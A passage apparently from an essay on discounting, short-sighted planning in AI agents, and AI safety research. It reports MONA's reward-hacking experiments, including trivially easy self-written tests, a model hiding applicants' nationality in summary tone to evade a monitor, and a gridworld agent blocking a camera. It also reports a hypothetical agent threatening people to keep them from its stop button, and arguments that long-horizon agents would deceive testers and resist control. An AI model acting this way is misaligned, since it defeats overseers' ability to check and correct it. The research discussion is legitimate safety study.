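An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead has a moving cut-off instead, and Lattimore and Hutter show how badly this can turn out. Their agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. It considers only the present step and the next one, and weighs them equally. At the first step it can choose between 1/2 now and 2/3 at the next step, so it plans to stop at the second. At the second step the choice is between 2/3 now and 3/4 at the next step, so it postpones again. It keeps postponing forever and never collects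 anything. An agent that multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay would stop at the third step and collect 3/4.

The postponing agent chooses the larger, later reward at every step, so it has no temptation to resist. It fails because it doesn't foresee that it will make the same choice again. Programs that play games often look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble of this kind, since few games have rewards arranged to produce it. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, do little harm if their total stays small.

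### Why would an agent bind its later self?

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later stages as other players in a game, each with its own preferences. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop at once or go on to step 2, where it chooses again. At step 1 it gives the three steps the weights 2, 1 and 2, but at step 2 it gives the remaining two steps the weights 3 and 1.

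| Course of action | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1 the agent would most like to continue and then wait. But at step 2 it will prefer the quick reward, so continuing is worth only 5 by its step 1 weights. It should therefore stop at step 1 and take the 8. Strotz called this consistent planning.

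If the agent could force itself to wait at step 2, it would get 9 instead of 8. Since it gives rewards at step 1 a weight of 2, it would be worth giving up as much as half a unit of reward at that step to gain this ability. The agent has the same reason to precommit that people do, even though it feels no craving or regret.

An agent that plays against its future selves must know exactly how its discount weights will change, and the game may have more than one equilibrium. The postponing agent, for example, could settle on stopping at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones, and these give different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting altogether. An agent that restricts its own later choices may also be harder for people to correct, which gives designers a further reason to avoid it.

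### Choosing one step at a time

Consistent discounting doesn't help an agent that can't tell what its actions will lead to. Many recent agents are built around a large language model, a program trained to predict text, which reasons in words about what to do next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that such agents often choose whichever next step looks best by itself, and so commit early to courses of action that end badly.

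They tested this with questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, it might go from the film to the director, then to a town and then to a country. The researchers made sure that every network contained a path to the answer and that each move had a known result, so an agent could not blame chance or missing information. They kept the language model and the scoring the same and varied only how the agent chose its moves:

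- A single-step agent took the next move with the highest score.
- Beam search kept several partial paths with the highest scores so far.
- Lookahead simulated a short way beyond each move before choosing.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulated many paths, usually three moves deep, and scored each path as a whole. It used these scores to revise its estimates of the first moves, made one move, and then planned again.

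The researchers also constructed traps, moves that scored well immediately but led to a worse part of the network.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent fell for a trap on its first move | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which it first went wrong | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| How often it recovered from that mistake | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

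Looking ahead helped agents avoid early mistakes and recover from those they made. Beam search, which keeps more paths open, did not protect agents from traps because it still ranked the paths by their immediate scores. In another test, the researchers forced every agent to make the same first move, and the methods performed equally well after a correct move but all failed after a trap. Much of the damage therefore came from the first choice.

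Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent that follows immediate scores can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose its scores rank move A above move B. We can design a world in which A leads to no reward and B leads to a reward as large as we like, and the agent will choose A. A wider beam doesn't help, because we can add enough high-scoring dead ends to fill it. In some of these worlds, looking one step further is enough to find the reward.

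The proof allows for scores that don't reflect what comes later. A designer could instead train an agent so that its score for a move already reflects where the move usually leads, as a good chess player sees at a glance that a move is weak. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this can work. In ALFWorld, a simulated environment where agents complete tasks through a series of tool calls, a model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 77.4% of the time, and one using FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. The trained model did some looking ahead, but it didn't search through possible futures as FLARE does. The experiments therefore show that agents need information about later consequences when they choose, but leave open whether they must get it by simulating the future on the spot.

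Agents that used FLARE still failed to recover from about 70% of their first errors, and FLARE needs more computation for each decision. The remaining failures came mostly from searching too little, getting stuck in loops or stopping too soon. The main experiments used models from 2024, such as LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the best agents of late 2026 perform.

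### Where do long tasks go wrong?

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested newer models (versions of GPT-5 and Claude) on tasks of increasing length. They collected more than 3,100 attempts at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. To lengthen a task, they added steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, or combined several short tasks into one. This let them distinguish tasks that require many steps from short tasks on which an agent wastes many moves.

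They sorted the failures into seven types. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a restriction in the instructions, came to dominate. One example of a planning error is an agent that deletes a database's backup before it has finished copying the data. A language model did most of the sorting. On a sample of 40 attempts, it agreed well with human judges, and better than they agreed with each other.

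Only some of these failures come from short-sightedness. An agent that deletes the backup too early has ignored a later consequence, but one that forgets a restriction may have fully considered the future and lost the information. Small errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish only about 37% of tasks that take 100 steps (0.99^100), however much it values the result.

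*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three things that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. A larger text window is not the same as a longer planning horizon, because an agent with a small window can complete a long task if the software around it keeps good summaries, while a model with a huge window may retain nothing from earlier sessions.

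Long tasks are also hard to learn from. If an agent takes 500 steps and receives only a pass or a fail at the end, it learns little about which steps were good. Chen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly give feedback on individual steps instead. This helps only if the person or program giving the feedback can recognise a step that will be useful later. The survey warns that researchers may train and test agents using the same mistaken idea of progress, in which case the test won't reveal the mistake.

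### Is this a form of appetite?

An agent that takes the highest-scoring next move resembles appetite as Aristotle describes it, because its evaluation leaves out later consequences. Such an agent is blind in the sense used earlier, as is Elster's earthworm.

The resemblance doesn't go much further. Aristotle's akratic woman has an appetite that opposes her judgement that she should leave the cake, but the single-step agent overrules no judgement of its own. Nor does the trap attract the agent by being closer in time, since the right move is just as close. Delaying everything by ten steps might make a person more patient, but nothing in the agent's scoring rule would make it more patient. Its failure is better described as a limit of local evaluation, which affects anything that judges a step without considering where it leads. This includes people, and some choices that look like giving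 in to appetite may be examples of it.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that all the language models it tested discounted delayed sums of money more steeply than people do, for amounts up to $1,000 and delays from one month to fifty years. The models were answering questions about imaginary money, so the result doesn't show that they would abandon a task for a quicker reward. Later models may also answer differently.

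### Do robots need emotions?

Simon argued that a mind with limited attention needs a way to interrupt what it is doing. A household robot that has to clean the floor, keep its battery charged and watch for fire needs one too. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) explains emotions by the effects of motives on one another. When something fulfils or frustrates one motive, or the agent imagines that it does, this can disturb the processes that other motives started. In a later post to Usenet, an early internet discussion system, Sloman credits Simon with the key idea. He says that an agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a largely unpredictable world, needs mechanisms that can incidentally produce emotional states. To feel those emotions, it would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself.

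This is a good argument for interrupts, but a weaker one for emotions. If the robot detects smoke, it must stop cleaning and call for help, but it doesn't have to keep thinking about the smoke for the rest of the afternoon, as the student keeps thinking about the laughter. Sloman claims only that the necessary mechanisms can produce such states, and a designer might prevent most of them.

A designer can also spare a robot some of the harm that interruptions do to people's plans. The robot can estimate in advance how much harm stopping would do at each stage of its plan, much as a surgeon decides before an operation to ignore her phone. When an alarm sounds, the robot only has to compare the stored estimate with the harm it expects from ignoring the alarm, though the estimate may be out of date.

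People will want some interrupts to work however valuable the agent's plan is. But an agent that counts being switched off as a loss has a reason to keep people from pressing its stop button. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a way to avoid this in hypothetical systems as capable as people. The agent plans in a model of the world where pressing the stop button doesn't stop it, then carries out the chosen action in the real world, where the button works. Because the button doesn't affect its plans, the agent has no direct reason to interfere with it.

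Holtman admits that an agent may still have an indirect reason to keep people from the button. For example, an agent built to make paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping, and might calculate that the threat would work better if the agent first blocked their way to the button.

### Emotions as a way of choosing goals

An agent with several goals also needs to decide which to pursue next when nothing is urgent. Gros (2021), in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, argues that neither people nor machines can do this by calculating the best course for a whole lifetime, because the computation needed grows faster the further ahead they try to predict a complex world, and because other people are trying to predict them at the same time. He thinks emotions solve the problem by rating very different activities on the same criteria.

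Gros's example is a program that can play Go, play chess or chat. After each game, it rates the experience by simple rules. Winning is satisfying, a game it nearly lost is challenging, and a game in which its chance of winning stayed above about 70% is boring. The program also has a preferred mixture of these experiences, which Gros calls its character, and it chooses activities to match that mixture. Suppose its character requires half of all games to be challenging, and 70% of Go games are challenging but only 20% of chess games are. If the program plays only these two games, it should choose Go 60% of the time (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%).

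The ratings apply to any activity, so a designer could add a new game without writing new emotions for it. Gros claims only that the ratings do the same job as human emotions, not that the program feels bored. But the ratings are based on finished activities, not their future consequences. A program that avoided boredom might drop a long project during its dull middle stretch, much as the student might stop revising. To prevent this, its designer would have to make progress towards the long-term goal one of the experiences the program seeks.

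### Emotion representations in language models

Language models learn from text full of human emotion, and researchers can find patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to words such as "calm" or "desperate". They can then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs, which is called steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes doing this with nine models, the largest with three billion parameters. Steering towards calm, hostility, happiness or desperation increased the measured activity for that emotion in every model, and steering away from calm reduced the activity for calm.

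The increases ranged from about 16 to more than 7,500 units, but most of this variation came from differences in how the models arrange their internal activity rather than from stronger emotion patterns. The paper calls the effect a change in behaviour, but its figures for all nine models measure activity inside the model, not whether a desperate-seeming model gives up a task or takes a smaller reward sooner. They show that the patterns respond to intervention, but not whether the patterns affect long-term plans.

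*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) urges caution about such findings. A pattern can influence what a model writes without the model feeling anything. A model needs some representation of fear to write about frightened people, so strengthening that pattern may only make it write more like a frightened person. The evidence that an emotion belongs to the system itself would be stronger if the pattern changed with the system's own history, such as repeated failures at its current task, and if the emotional language in its training text could not fully explain the pattern.

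### Making an agent short-sighted on purpose

Some researchers want agents to be short-sighted, because a plan that nobody can foresee is hard to supervise. Holtman describes an agent that goes on acting indefinitely but never plans more than N steps ahead. He gives three reasons why this might be safer:

- The agent will never invest in new abilities that pay off only after more than N steps, so people have less to foresee when they supervise it.
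- Mistakes in its goals that concern only the distant future have no immediate effect on what it does.
- If people ever had to fight it, they could exploit its inability to look further ahead.

An agent that plans only N steps ahead can still do great harm within those steps. Its cut-off also moves forward as it acts, like that of Lattimore and Hutter's postponing agent, so it may put off a useful task forever if waiting always seems slightly better. A small N makes the agent easier to supervise but leaves it unable to choose an unrewarding first step for the sake of a distant goal.

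Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep some of that ability. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses actions for the reward they bring now and the rewards they make possible later. A MONA agent learns only from the reward for its present step plus a score from an overseer, who judges how useful the step will be in the long run:

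- Ordinary learning maximises the reward now plus the expected later rewards.
- MONA maximises the reward now plus the overseer's approval now.

The overseer supplies the foresight, and the agent has an immediate incentive to follow it. Similarly, Hume's government gives people a present interest in a good they would otherwise neglect.

MONA addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early step makes a later cheat possible. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

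In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward when the program passed. The ordinary learner learned to write correct but very easy tests that poor code could pass. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary learner described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, then used the tone to decide. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality didn't catch this. MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.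 When the researchers once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, the ordinary learner still relied on tone, so the penalty doesn't seem to explain the concealment.

The last setting was a simple grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Even if this took 20 extra steps, the second box would add 0.8 to its total reward. The agent that optimised only one step at a time never learned to do this. When the researchers made the overseer's scores less accurate, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which they succeeded without cheating.

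Farquhar and colleagues found that the overseer must not base approval on what actually happens after the step, because doing so brings back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove. In one version, a fixed copy of the model finished each loan decision and the result determined the approval score. The agent soon learned again to pass on nationality through the tone of its summary.

### What short-sightedness costs

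A MONA agent will seldom learn a good plan that no overseer would think of, because the overseer has to see why each step is useful. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would be unlikely to have approved it in advance. Go has exact rules for winning, so a surprising plan that wins is a good one. But when designers have only a rough measure of what they want, they may not be able to tell whether a surprising plan with a high score is brilliant or a cheat.

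MONA also doesn't address cheating within a single step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear, and it leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about that step. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the researcher Richard Ngo's doubt that short-sighted training ensures short-sighted conduct. A model may learn to pursue aims over many steps even if its training never rewarded this. MONA removes one incentive for long-term scheming but can't guarantee that the agent has no other. For these reasons, and because the risks from AI systems seemed limited in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended closer monitoring for those systems and proposed MONA for much more capable ones.

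### Should anyone build long-term planners?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) go further in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, arguing that an agent which plans over a long period has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, whether or not it learned by reinforcement learning. Almost any distant goal is easier to reach if nobody can interfere. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent, since one that plans far enough ahead could behave well to pass the test and gain more freedom later. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, presents the proposal as a response to AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

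The argument about testing holds only if an agent can recognise a test and has a reason to care about what follows it. Holtman's agent has no such reason if the benefits of passing are more than N steps away. Good test results are weaker evidence of safety for a capable agent with a long horizon than for a simple machine.

One objection to a ban is that it would rule out much of what makes agents useful. The work on long tasks suggests that agents fail partly because they don't consider where their early steps lead, and methods such as FLARE correct this by making them look further ahead. FLARE normally looks three moves ahead, far short of the planning that worries Cohen and colleagues, but someone has to decide where useful foresight becomes dangerous. MONA suggests that an agent might complete long tasks without optimising for distant results, so a rule covering every agent with a long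 task would go beyond the danger Cohen and colleagues describe.

*Position* (2025) shares the concern about catastrophic risks from agents that can plan, but argues that regulation should depend on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which are easier to observe than how far ahead they plan. Holtman's agent plans only N steps ahead, so it might escape a ban on long-term planners, but it acts indefinitely, so a rule about autonomous action could still apply to it. If an agent planned years ahead but asked for permission before every step, the ban could apply to it even if the rule about autonomous action didn't. People could stop this agent at any point, but they might have to judge each step without knowing its purpose.
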